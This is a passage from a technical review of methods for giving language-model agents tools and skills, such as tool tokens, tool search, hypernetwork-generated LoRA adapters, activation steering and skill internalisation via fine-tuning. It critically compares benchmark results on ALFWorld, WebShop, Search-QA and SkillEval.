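| Keyword search | 27.8 | 32.4 |

Embedding search compares a vector for the request with a vector for each tool's description. It beat the standard tool tokens on short requests, even though it needed no training on these tools. The test may favour it somewhat, because Hathidara and colleagues drew the correct answers from groups of tools with similar embeddings. Tool tokens did far better after training on short requests, but a developer would have to know in advance how users will phrase their requests.

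The model was also bad at answering questions about the tools it could find. On multiple-choice questions about what a given token's tool does, it scored 55.4% after memorisation but only 31.4% after retrieval training; guessing would give 25%. Hathidara and colleagues compare it to a lookup table. The low score depends on the model, however. Versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size, scored between 62% and 74% after the same two stages when each tool had a single token. The best of them found 57.0% of tools from short requests, slightly more than embedding search.

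### Tool search in current models

The main alternative for current models is to keep tool definitions as text and load them on demand. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude becomes much worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. The definitions for a typical setup with five connected services also take about 55,000 tokens before any work begins. With tool search, Claude starts with a search function and perhaps a few common tools. It searches the names and descriptions of the rest, and the system loads the three to five best matches. This usually cuts the tokens spent on definitions by more than 85%.

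Tool search can also improve accuracy. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, it raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that having many tools in the prompt hurts better models less.

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar system for GPT-5.4 and later models. Developers group functions under a short description, and the model loads a group's definitions when it needs them. The forum post *GPT-5.4 deep dive* reports that this reduced total token use by 47% in OpenAI's tests. But each search adds a step and may not find the right tool.

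None of these tests compares tool search with tool tokens on the same model, so it is unclear which would choose better on a current frontier model. Search is more practical, because both companies' systems take tools as text definitions, and adding a token requires access to the model's output embeddings. Recent work on tool tokens therefore uses open models or specialised systems. *GRAFT* (2026) trains tool tokens for planning tasks that need several tools in order. *AGR* (2026) uses them in a search engine with a fixed set of tools, where one token calls a function and another carries the result back. Tool tokens suit this setting because the tools rarely change and every extra token slows the search.

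### When the tools change

With tool search, a developer adds a tool by writing a definition. With ToolkenGPT, the developer also has to collect examples and train a new vector, although the other vectors can stay as they are. Adding a tool to ToolGen requires further training of the whole model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGen can't use entirely new tools or tools whose purpose has changed. It can handle small changes, such as a renamed argument, because it reads the current documentation before writing the call.

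*Chain-of-Tools* (2025) computes each tool's vector from its text description, so tools don't need separate training. A small trained network produces a vector for each tool and another for the agent's current need, and the agent calls the tool whose vector matches best. The language model stays frozen, and a new tool can be added with only a description, as in embedding search.

Changing the model also causes problems. A text definition still works with a new model, but a tool vector makes sense only alongside the hidden states of the model it was trained with. People also can't read or correct the vector. If the simulator's designers made desks safe to sit on, they could change a written rule in seconds, but nobody could find that rule among the 5,120 numbers for the action "sit".

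## How is a written skill turned into a detachable set of weights?

A tool token affects which tool a model calls, but a skill also has to guide what the model does between calls. An adapter can do this because it changes the computation inside the model's layers. An operator converts a SKILL.md file into an adapter once, and the agent then works without the file in its prompt.

### What re-reading a skill costs

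In the ALFWorld tests of *LatentSkill*, prompts averaged 440 tokens per step without a skill and 1,210 with one. Agents with the skill in their prompt took about 31 steps per task, so they processed roughly 37,000 prompt tokens per task, of which about 24,000 were copies of the skill. With the skill in an adapter, the prompt went back to 440 tokens per step. The agents also needed slightly fewer steps, so the total fell to about 12,500 tokens.

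The token saving depends on what else is in the prompt. It averaged 63.9% on ALFWorld, where prompts are short, and was 71.8% on Search-QA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine. *Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) saved only 6.6% per step on software tasks, probably because source code and command output fill most of the prompt. Many providers also discount text that repeats from one call to the next, so the bill may fall by a smaller percentage than the token count.

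### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Qwen3-8B, the open-weight model in most of these experiments, has 36 layers, and the matrix that computes attention queries in each layer has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Retraining one such matrix means adjusting 16.8 million numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead keep the original matrix $W$ frozen and add the product of two thin ones:

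$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

Here $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The number $r$ is called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. A small invented case with rank 1 shows how two thin matrices produce a full one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

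Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row must be a multiple of the same row. With rank 8, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ numbers, or 0.4% of the number of entries in the matrix.

Training uses gradient descent as usual but adjusts only $A$ and $B$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory for training by a factor of three. An operator can add the product of $A$ and $B$ to $W$ before running the model, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and subtract it later to remove the skill.

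The adapters in *LatentSkill* have rank 8 and cover seven matrices in each of the model's 36 layers. Each adapter has 21.8 million parameters, about 0.3% of the model's size, according to *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026). An adapter saves tokens, but at two bytes per parameter it takes up 44 megabytes, thousands of times more than the text file it replaces.

### Training one adapter per skill

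The direct route is to train a separate adapter for each skill. Zhang and Qi do this with demonstrations that a language model writes from the skill document:

1. The model reads the SKILL.md and invents requests that would call for the skill.
2. It reads the document again and answers each request as the skill prescribes, in under 700 words.
3. Training gives the model only the skill's name and the request, and adjusts the adapter to make the demonstrated answer more likely.

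If $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ its answer, $M$ the frozen model and $A_s$ the adapter for skill $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\sum_i \sum_t \log P(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t};\ M + A_s)$$

where $t$ counts the tokens of the answer. The answers reflect the document, but the model in training never sees it. The adapter has to make up the difference. For the spreadsheet skill, the demonstrations would keep computing totals in Python and reopening the saved file, and the adapter would learn those habits. The pipeline does not run the demonstrations, however, so a wrong command in one of them could become part of the skill.

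Zhang and Qi tested the method with Qwen3.6-27B on 21 software skills, with ten tasks for each. Each adapter had about 6 million numbers and took up 24 megabytes. The agent solved 65 of the 210 tasks with the adapters, 54 with the full skill text and 59 with no skill. The adapters did better than the text on eight skills, worse on three and equally well on ten. Their 5.2-point lead over the text has a standard error of about 4.4 points if the two sets of results are independent, so it could be due to chance. Zhang and Qi also used one of the 21 test skills to compare adapter ranks and numbers of demonstrations, which slightly favours their method.

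Zhang and Qi also loaded the wrong adapter on purpose. On the skills in this test, the agent solved 46.7% of tasks with the right adapter, 36.7% with the adapter for the most similar other skill and 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar. With the right document in the prompt, it also solved 35.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that adapters are robust to mistakes in choosing a skill. Another reading is that much of what the adapters learned applies to any software task, such as inspecting files first and checking the result afterwards, while about ten points came from the skill itself. A single adapter trained on all the demonstrations did worse than the separate adapters on all six skills compared, although with ten tasks per skill, some of those differences were a single task.

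The drawback of this route is that every new or revised skill needs its own demonstrations and training run.

### A network that writes adapters

A hypernetwork needs compute-heavy training only once, for all skills. It takes a text as input and outputs the numbers in $A$ and $B$. Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, applied this idea to short descriptions of language tasks. Converting a whole skill document is harder, because the output is millions of numbers that have to work together across layers.

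Both *LatentSkill* and *Parametric Skills* use the design that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, developed for documents in general. It uses the language model itself to read the text:

1. The model reads the document, followed by a series of extra "memory" tokens whose embeddings come from training. A small permanent adapter helps the model summarise the document in these positions.
2. The hypernetwork collects the model's hidden states at the memory tokens from every layer.
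3. A smaller transformer passes information between these states, alternately across layers and across tokens, so that the weights for an early layer can take account of later ones.
4. The program cuts the resulting numbers into pieces and arranges them as $A$ and $B$ for each matrix.

Liu and colleagues choose the number of memory tokens so that the states hold at least as many numbers as the adapter needs:

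$$m = \left\lceil \frac{rD}{H} \right\rceil$$

where $H$ is the length of a hidden state and $D$ adds up the input and output sizes of all the matrices in one layer. For Qwen3-8B at rank 8, $D$ is 75,776 and $H$ is 4,096, which gives 148 memory tokens. Over 36 layers, their states contain the 21.8 million numbers of the finished adapter.

Once the hypernetwork is trained, it generates the adapter for a new skill in a single pass. To change a rule in the skill, people edit the document and generate the adapter again, much as a programmer edits source code and recompiles it.

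### Reconstruct the document, then imitate a teacher

No collection of correct adapters exists for a hypernetwork to copy, so its training judges each adapter by what the model does with it. In the first stage of *LatentSkill*, the hypernetwork $G_\phi$ reads one of about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub and writes an adapter. The model loads the adapter and has to reproduce the document from an instruction $q$ that contains none of it. If $z$ is the document, the loss is

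$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\sum_j \log p_{\theta \oplus G_\phi(s)}(z_j \mid q,\, z_{<j})$$

where $s$ is the text that the hypernetwork read and $\theta \oplus G_\phi(s)$ means the frozen weights $\theta$ with the adapter loaded. In half of the examples $s$ is the whole document. In the other half it is only the beginning, and the model has to complete the rest. The gradient passes back through the frozen model and the adapter to the hypernetwork, whose parameters $\phi$ are the only ones that change.

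A model that can recite "write the numbers, not formulas" may still write formulas. The second stage therefore trains on tasks. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, supplied 237 complete trajectories from ALFWorld and 500 from Search-QA, covering eight skills. At each step $t$, the model sees the history $h_t$ without the skill and has to produce the teacher's output $y^*_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}} = -\sum_t \sum_j \log p_{\theta \oplus G_\phi(s)}(y^*_{t,j} \mid h_t,\, y^*_{t,<j})$$

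The same adapter stays loaded for the whole trajectory, so it has to encode information that is useful at every step, not only the next action.

*Parametric Skills* uses the same two losses on more data, in three stages. The first reconstructs about 101,000 skills and gives extra weight to code, procedures and instructions, because a short but vital rule hardly affects an average over the whole document. The combined loss is

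$$\mathcal{L} = 0.75\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 0.25\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} + \tfrac{2}{6}\mathcal{L}_{\text{procedure}} + \tfrac{3}{6}\mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

Suppose a 1,000-token document contains one 20-token instruction, some code and a procedure. The instruction accounts for 2% of the loss in a plain average, but 14% here, with 1.5% from the first term and 12.5% from the last. The measured benefit was small. A language model judging the reconstructions scored them 39.7 out of 100 with the extra weights and 38.4 without, which means much of the content was still missing or wrong.

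The second stage has about 115,000 examples of a skill in use, and the third has about 12,700 trajectories from the coding harness OpenCode. On SkillEval, a benchmark of agent tasks that call for one to three skills, Qwen3.5-9B scored 63.1 with the full procedure and 60.2 with no skill. The score fell to 59.9 without reconstruction, 54.0 without the OpenCode trajectories, and 50.1 without the second stage. Practice in using skills therefore mattered more than memorising their text, and without enough practice the hypernetwork produced adapters that made the agent perform worse than it did with no skill.

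### How well the generated adapters work

The table gives the main results of *LatentSkill* with Qwen3-8B, in percent. ALFWorld's seen tasks take place in rooms that also appear in its training tasks, and its unseen tasks take place in new rooms.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 | 28.1 |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 | 32.6 |
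| Full fine-tuning, skill in the prompt | 53.6 | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| One trained adapter per skill | 45.7 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| SHINE hypernetwork | 59.3 | 61.2 | 34.1 |
| LatentSkill hypernetwork | 74.3 | 69.4 | 35.6 |

On two sets of ALFWorld tasks, the hypernetwork's adapters beat the in-context skills by 21.4 points (30 of 140 tasks) and 13.4 points (18 of 134). SHINE, trained on the same teacher trajectories but without the skill documents, had a lead about a third as large. With Llama3-8B, the hypernetwork's adapters beat the in-context skills by 15.7 and 7.4 points.

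The gain of 3.0 points on Search-QA comes almost entirely from two of the benchmark's seven question sets, the same two that supplied the training trajectories. On those two, the agent answered 92 more questions correctly with the adapters than with the in-context skills. On the other five, which have 2,125 questions in total, it answered two more correctly. The adapters did better on some of the five but clearly worse on two sets that require combining facts from several pages.

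Results were better on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, even though the second training stage included no shopping trajectories. All the scores were low, but the adapter raised the average from 10.3 out of 100 with no skill to 23.9, while putting the skill in the prompt lowered it to 6.7.

*Parametric Skills* tested three models and added another baseline, a plain adapter trained on examples of the benchmark's kind of task. The agent using this adapter had no skill text on ALFWorld but could read the skills on SkillEval. The SkillEval figures are averages over four runs.

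| Benchmark and model | No skill | Skill in the prompt | Plain adapter | Hypernetwork adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 57.3 | 63.5 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 63.1 |

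On ALFWorld, the generated adapters beat the in-context skills by 17.5 to 65.7 points. But the plain adapter, made without a skill document, came within six tasks out of 274 of the generated adapters with Qwen3-8B, and within two with Qwen3.5-9B. So most of the gain with those models seems to come from training on household tasks, and little from converting the document. Only the smallest model did much better with the generated adapters than with the plain one, solving 22 more tasks.

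The hypernetwork probably had such practice too. The number of its training examples classed as "other" rose from 1,778 in the first stage to 44,574 in the second, an increase close to the 43,347 ALFWorld examples used to train the plain adapter.

On SkillEval, which is closer to ordinary agent work, the lead over in-context skills shrinks to between 0.04 and 6.41 points. The plain adapter with readable skills did better than the hypernetwork's adapters for two of the three models and was 1.1 points behind for the third, less than the standard deviation between runs. A developer who has trajectories and can train an adapter may therefore do about as well by training the agent to use skills and leaving the skills as text. This keeps them readable but gives up the token savings.

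### Why the two sets of results can't be compared

*LatentSkill* and *Parametric Skills* both tested Qwen3-8B on the same 274 ALFWorld tasks with a skill in the prompt. The agent solved about 54% of the tasks in *LatentSkill* and 76% in *Parametric Skills*. With *LatentSkill*'s adapters, it solved 72%, so comparing that result with the *Parametric Skills* baseline would make adapters appear to hurt performance.

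The skill documents explain at most part of the gap, since scores with no skill also differ, at 45% and 57%. The setup also matters. In *Parametric Skills*, the agent sees a full record of its earlier reasoning and actions at every step. In *LatentSkill*, the agent must have worked from a much shorter history, because its prompts without a skill averaged only 440 tokens, while it wrote about 500 tokens per step.

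The adapter baselines differ even more. SHINE solved 60% of the tasks in the first paper, which trained it on ALFWorld trajectories, and 19% in the second, which gave it 2,000 examples from a mixed collection. Separately trained adapters reached about 48% in the first paper, where 237 trajectories had to cover five skills. The plain adapter in the second paper learned from 41,686 single steps and reached 91%. The 48% result in *LatentSkill* is therefore poor evidence that hypernetworks produce better adapters than direct training does, because the directly trained adapters may have had too few examples.

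Comparisons within one paper are safer because they use the same model, harness and tasks. But the size of a gain still depends on how well the in-context baseline was set up. An adapter has far more room to improve on a baseline of 54% than on one of 76%.

### Shifting activations instead of weights

Li and Chen (2026), in *SKILL2STEER*, leave the model's matrices alone and change its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Their hypernetwork reads a skill document and writes two thin matrices per layer. If $h$ is the output of a layer, the next layer receives

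$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, W_{\text{up}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in $h$ to eight, and $W_{\text{up}}$ turns those eight back into a shift of 4,096 numbers. A skill for Qwen3-8B takes $36 \times 2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096$, or about 2.36 million numbers. That is less than a ninth of the size of an adapter from *LatentSkill*, because each layer needs one pair of matrices instead of seven.

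Li and Chen report that with their method, 37.9% of answers on Search-QA exactly matched the reference, compared with 35.6% for *LatentSkill* and 28.1% for the unmodified model. The 28.1% is the same as the figure in *LatentSkill*. When Li and Chen ran the unmodified model in their own setup, it got about 31.6% right, so the shift added about six points rather than the 9.8 in their abstract. Reaching 37.9% also required switching the shift off after the first search on questions that need several facts. With the shift on throughout, the score was 35.7%, within a few questions of *LatentSkill*'s.

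Li and Chen then gave the hypernetwork the wrong skill document. On questions that need only one fact, accuracy was 46.6% with the right document, 46.3% with another search skill and 47.9% with a skill from a different field. An average of nine skills scored 47.1%. A random shift of the same size did no better than no shift at all. The trained shift was clearly useful, but not because of the particular document's content. They found the same with LoRA adapters.

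The shift seems to have taught the agent to write little and search before answering. Without the shift, the model wrote an average of 2,238 characters per step and often answered before searching. Adding it cut the average to 45 characters, and the model then searched first on 99.9% of questions. Every skill for this benchmark requires this habit, so a hypernetwork can lower its loss by producing weights that instil it, whatever document it reads.

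*Mostly Reading* (2026) reports a similar effect for adapters made from ordinary documents, in tests where the model could also read the document. An adapter made from a random other document recovered about four fifths of the improvement. With Zhang and Qi's software skills, a wrong adapter lowered the score by about ten points, so content can matter more when skills prescribe different procedures. Any evaluation of generated adapters should include a wrong-document test, because a higher score alone could reflect a general habit rather than a converted skill.

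Activation shifts can also be trained directly, without a hypernetwork. In *Latent Harness*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) trained one on an agent's successful trajectories and compared it with LoRA adapters on 95 questions that require several tool calls. The agent answered 57 questions correctly with the shift, 52 with a LoRA adapter of the same size, and 59 with an adapter that had eleven times as many parameters. Between two runs of another setting, 14 answers changed although the total stayed the same, so gaps of two to five questions are weak evidence for either method.

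### Merging accepted skills into one running adapter

An agent can also use a hypernetwork to learn while it works. In *Parametric Skills*, a language model writes a skill for the task at hand, the hypernetwork converts it into an adapter, and the agent attempts the task. If a verifier rejects the result, the skill text is revised using the verifier's feedback, and the hypernetwork produces a new adapter for another try.

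When the verifier accepts a result, the adapter also becomes part of a global adapter $G$, which carries experience from one task to the next. The procedure first scales the accepted adapter $\Delta_t$ to a standard size, so that an unusually large one can't dominate, and then takes a weighted average:

$$G_t = 0.9\, G_{t-1} + 0.1\, \frac{\Delta_t}{\lVert \Delta_t \rVert}$$

On the next task, the model uses that task's own adapter plus $0.05\,G_t$. Rejected adapters leave $G$ unchanged. Each accepted skill starts with a weight of 10% in $G$, and that weight shrinks by a tenth each time another skill is accepted. It is about 3.5% after ten more accepted skills and about 1% after 22. The global adapter therefore favours recent tasks and habits that many tasks share, and a rule that only one early task needed soon fades.

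Qwen3-8B's score on SkillEval's single-skill tasks rose from 46.9 to 53.2 with revision, and to 56.5 when the global adapter was added. Revision gives the agent feedback and further attempts at the same task, which the baseline doesn't get, so the first gain partly reflects extra tries. The second gain is a fairer test of the global adapter, but it is 3.3 points with a standard deviation of 3.1 across runs. *Parametric Skills* describes the experiment as small and preliminary, and does not compare the global adapter with the obvious alternative, a text file of lessons from earlier tasks.

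Other groups are trying related designs. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the hypernetwork's internal states before they become adapters, which worked better than averaging finished adapters. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback.

### Where adapters can be used

An adapter works only with the model it was made for. As Swadha and colleagues point out, an adapter for Qwen does not load on Llama, and customers cannot load one onto a model offered only through its provider's interface. A SKILL.md file has neither restriction. The experiments on agent skills used open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, and small models are often poor at following long instructions. With Qwen3.5-4B, for example, the skill text lowered the ALFWorld score. Stronger models may benefit more from the text,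 in which case an adapter would add less.

A hypernetwork is also normally tied to one model. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) made it easier to adapt one to a new model by training most of the network on five small models and then fitting thin input and output layers to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They tested only how well the large model could reproduce documents, not whether it could act on them. Given the correct text up to each point, it predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without. The advantage held for documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest in training. At 8,192 tokens it had almost vanished, and at 16,384 tokens the adapter made predictions much worse. A SKILL.md at the recommended limit of 5,000 tokens is longer than any document this hypernetwork was trained on.

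All three methods for agent skills also received the right skill for each task. Zhang and Qi took it from the benchmark's labels, *Parametric Skills* read the type of household task from the game file, and *LatentSkill* assumed that the right skill had been selected. In real use, the harness or the agent has to choose. If the agent chooses, the names and descriptions of all installed skills stay in the prompt, even when the skills themselves are adapters.

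Changing skills in the middle of a task can also add computation. A model normally stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed, and those results depend on its weights. *Parametric Skills* notes that loading a different adapter can make the stored results useless, so the model has to process the conversation again. Replacing a skill document in the prompt causes the same problem, but only for the text after it. The savings are therefore most dependable when an agent uses one skill for a whole task, as in most of these experiments.

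## How are skills trained into the model's own weights?

An agent that uses adapters still has to choose one for each task and load it. Internalisation avoids both steps by training the skill into the model's own weights.

The simplest recipe has two stages. The model first attempts practice tasks with the skill document in its prompt, and the successful trajectories become training data. Fine-tuning then deletes the document and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and actions without it. If $c^-$ is the prompt and history without the skill, and $y_t$ is a token that the model wrote while it could read the skill, the loss is

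$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{drop}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c^-,\, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. As with Zhang and Qi's adapters, the weights have to make up for the missing text, but here the demonstrations are real attempts that succeeded.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the skill adds to this training. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 39.4% of ALFWorld's household tasks with no skill and 67.5% with one in its prompt. Fine-tuning it on 773 of its own successful runs, produced without a skill, raised the no-skill score to 54.7%. When the 773 successful runs were instead produced with the skill, and the document then deleted, the score reached 82.5%. The skill therefore made the runs much more useful for training, and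 the fine-tuned model did better without the document than the original model did with it.

### SKILL0 withdraws the skills during training

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, use reinforcement learning instead of imitation and take the skills away while training is still running. Their procedure has four parts:

1. Before training, they sort the skills into files by type of task and set aside matching validation tasks for each file. ALFWorld has six files.
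2. The agent attempts each training task eight times with the active files in its prompt. To save tokens, the harness turns the skills and the history into a compressed image. The reward depends on success, with a smaller term for compression.
3. Every ten training steps, the agent attempts the validation tasks with and without skills. The difference in accuracy for file $k$ is its helpfulness, $\Delta_k$.
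4. The procedure drops every file that no longer helps and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to a limit that shrinks to zero.

With $N$ files and $N_S$ stages of training, the limit in stage $s$ is

$$M^{(s)} = \left\lceil N \cdot \frac{N_S - s}{N_S - 1} \right\rceil$$

With six skill files and three stages, the agent trains with six files in the first stage, three in the second and none in the last. Suppose that in the second stage the files for heating, cooling, cleaning and moving two objects raise accuracy by 12, 8, 5 and 3 points, and the other two make no difference. The procedure keeps the three that help most, which are the files for heating, cooling and cleaning.

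The learning method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ earns reward $R_i$, its group-relative advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose an agent tries four times to heat a mug and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. If all four attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the group provides no information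 about which actions were better.

Skills help early in training because they make groups with no successful attempt rarer. With image prompts, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 17.6% of ALFWorld tasks without skills and 23.8% with them. If every task were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain no success 21% of the time without skills and 11% with them. In Lu and colleagues' training runs, the helpfulness of the skill files first rose as the model learned to use them, then fell towards zero as it learned to do without them.

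SKILL0's trained 3B agent solved 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks with no skill in its prompt. AgentOCR, which uses the same image format but no skills in training, solved 78.2%, and an agent trained by GRPO with ordinary text solved 79.9%. On WebShop, SKILL0 completed 66.4% of 128 tasks and AgentOCR completed 56.3%.

The reported gain of 6.6 points on Search-QA is less convincing because it comes almost entirely from Bamboogle, one of the seven question sets, where accuracy rose from 24.0% to 63.7%. On the other six, SKILL0 averaged 37.0%, compared with 36.0% for AgentOCR and 38.1% for GRPO with text. With the 7B model, SKILL0 and AgentOCR were level on those six sets.

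Withdrawing the skills gradually seems to matter. When Lu and colleagues kept a limit of six files throughout training, removing the skills at test time lowered the ALFWorld score by 13.3 points. When the limit shrank during training, removing them raised the score by 1.6 points. Choosing which files to keep at random, instead of by helpfulness, lowered the score without skills to 62.9%.

Liu, He and colleagues got a much weaker result when they ported SKILL0 to their own training software and used it to train Qwen3.5-4B. The model solved 81.0% of the 274 ALFWorld test tasks after 19.1 hours of training, while GRPO with no skills solved 92.0% after 5.7 hours. These are single runs, and the port may have lost important details. Still, the 30-task gap makes it doubtful that SKILL0's lead over plain reinforcement learning carries over to newer models.

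### SkillCore removes skills from real users' runs

SKILL0 needs simulated tasks that an agent can attempt thousands of times. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on recordings of agents working for real users. Only 3.2% of about 3.35 million trajectories contained a successful skill load followed by another action. Many of the other tasks may not have needed a skill, so this figure doesn't measure missed opportunities. But with skills loaded so rarely, a better skill document would reach few users, while a change to the model's weights would reach them all.

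SkillCore trains general skills, such as a method for debugging, into the weights. It keeps task-specific skills as documents because they depend on things the model cannot know, like private interfaces. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the quality of a sample of 44,960 trajectories and how widely each skill applies. A program or Claude then edited the good trajectories that had a general skill, removing the "scaffolding", which included the call that loaded the skill, the returned document, remarks about using it and later visits to its files. The user's request and the agent's other actions stayed. After automatic checks, 10,037 edited trajectories remained.

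To test general skills, Liu, Ai and colleagues stopped 348 recorded runs just before the agent loaded a skill, then had each model continue for up to three rounds without the skill document. Claude Opus 4.8 compared these continuations with the original model's and scored each from 1 to 5. For task-specific skills, the researchers stopped 228 runs at the same point and checked whether the model still tried to load the skill.

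| Model and training | Judge prefers it to original | Change in judge's score | Tries to load a general skill | Tries to load a task-specific skill | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | – | – | 16.7% | 50.0% | 4.2% |
| Edited runs only | 82.8% | +1.23 | 2.6% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Edited and intact runs | 75.9% | +1.00 | 19.5% | 52.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, original | – | – | 33.6% | 65.4% | 43.4% |
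| Edited runs only | 62.4% | +0.45 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 44.8% |
| Edited and intact runs | 54.9% | +0.22 | 30.2% | 65.8% | 45.0% |

The headline improvements of 54.4% and 24.8% come from models trained only on edited runs, and the larger model needed twice as much data to reach its figure. The recommended version adds one intact run for every four edited ones and improves scores by 42.8% and 7.3%. These percentages are also hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. The 54.4% improvement, for example, is a rise from about 2.3 to 3.5.

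Some of the improvement probably has little to do with particular skills. On tasks whose skill did not appear in the final training data, the judge preferred the 8B model trained on edited runs 82.2% of the time, close to its overall rate. This resembles the tests in which an adapter made from the wrong document worked nearly as well as one made from the right document. Training on the same runs with the scaffolding left in produced a smaller gain for the 8B model and a loss for the 72B model. But the models trained this way often spent their turns trying to load a document that the test withheld, which put them at a disadvantage.

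The evaluation may also favour behaviour that Claude had already rated highly, because the same Claude model selected the runs, edited many of them and judged the results. The test replays recorded tool results instead of running the agent's commands, so it does not measure whether the agent would have finished the task.

### References to a document that is no longer there

Training data can still mention a skill after the skill is deleted from the prompt. A successful ALFWorld run may include a sentence such as "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp". Fine-tuning on this run without the skill document trains the model to refer to guidance that is missing from its prompt.

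Liu, He and colleagues call this context misalignment, or CoMi. It occurs when an output explicitly refers to guidance or another source that does not appear in the visible context, either literally or in equivalent form. A wrong action or a mistaken belief does not count. Their measure is the percentage of test trajectories with at least one such reference,

$$\text{CoMi} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

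where $C_i$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ contains one and 0 otherwise. Another language model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, does the checking, and human reviewers agreed with 255 of 260 references that it flagged.

They compared two ways of fine-tuning on runs produced with a skill. The first keeps the document in the training prompt and the second drops it. The table gives success and CoMi on tests without the skill, in percent:

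| Training | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 9B | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 / 1.5 | 48.2 / 0.4 | 6.8 / 0.6 | 6.6 / 0.0 |
| Skill kept | 76.3 / 1.8 | 74.8 / 2.2 | 35.4 / 1.4 | 43.0 / 0.2 |
| Skill dropped | 83.9 / 16.1 | 82.8 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 46.0 | 46.8 / 12.2 |
| Dropped, references masked | 85.0 / 4.4 | 85.8 / 1.8 | 41.6 / 3.4 | 47.0 / 1.0 |
| Dropped, references rewritten | 85.4 / 1.8 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 37.4 / 13.2 | 49.2 / 0.8 |

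A model trained with the skill document in its prompt learns to act on that text, which is then absent at test time. Its success rate was 3.8 to 8.0 points lower than when the document was dropped during training, although the WebShop differences could be due to chance. The gap was much larger when Liu, He and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, with the 4B model solving 51.8% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with the document and 80.3% when trained without it. Dropping the document improves results, but up to 46% of the trajectories then refer to something that is not in the prompt.

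Telling the model not to mention the skill while it produced the training runs raised the share of runs that referred to the missing material from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks. Part of the increase came from runs that referred to the instruction itself.

The remedy in the last two rows of the table, called Context-Grounded Skill Internalization (CGSI), finds the problem sentences with a small trained detector. For each token, it compares the probability that the original model gives with and without the skill in view:

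$$\Delta_t = \log q(y_t \mid c^+,\, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid c^-,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the original model, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the contexts with and without the skill. If the word "skills" has a probability of 20% in $c^+$ and 0.1% in $c^-$, the difference is $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. Sensible plans also become more likely when the model can read the skill, so the detector also uses the model's hidden states, which carry information about a sentence's meaning. Training then either ignores the selected sentences (masking) or uses versions that Kimi has rewritten to make sense without the skill.

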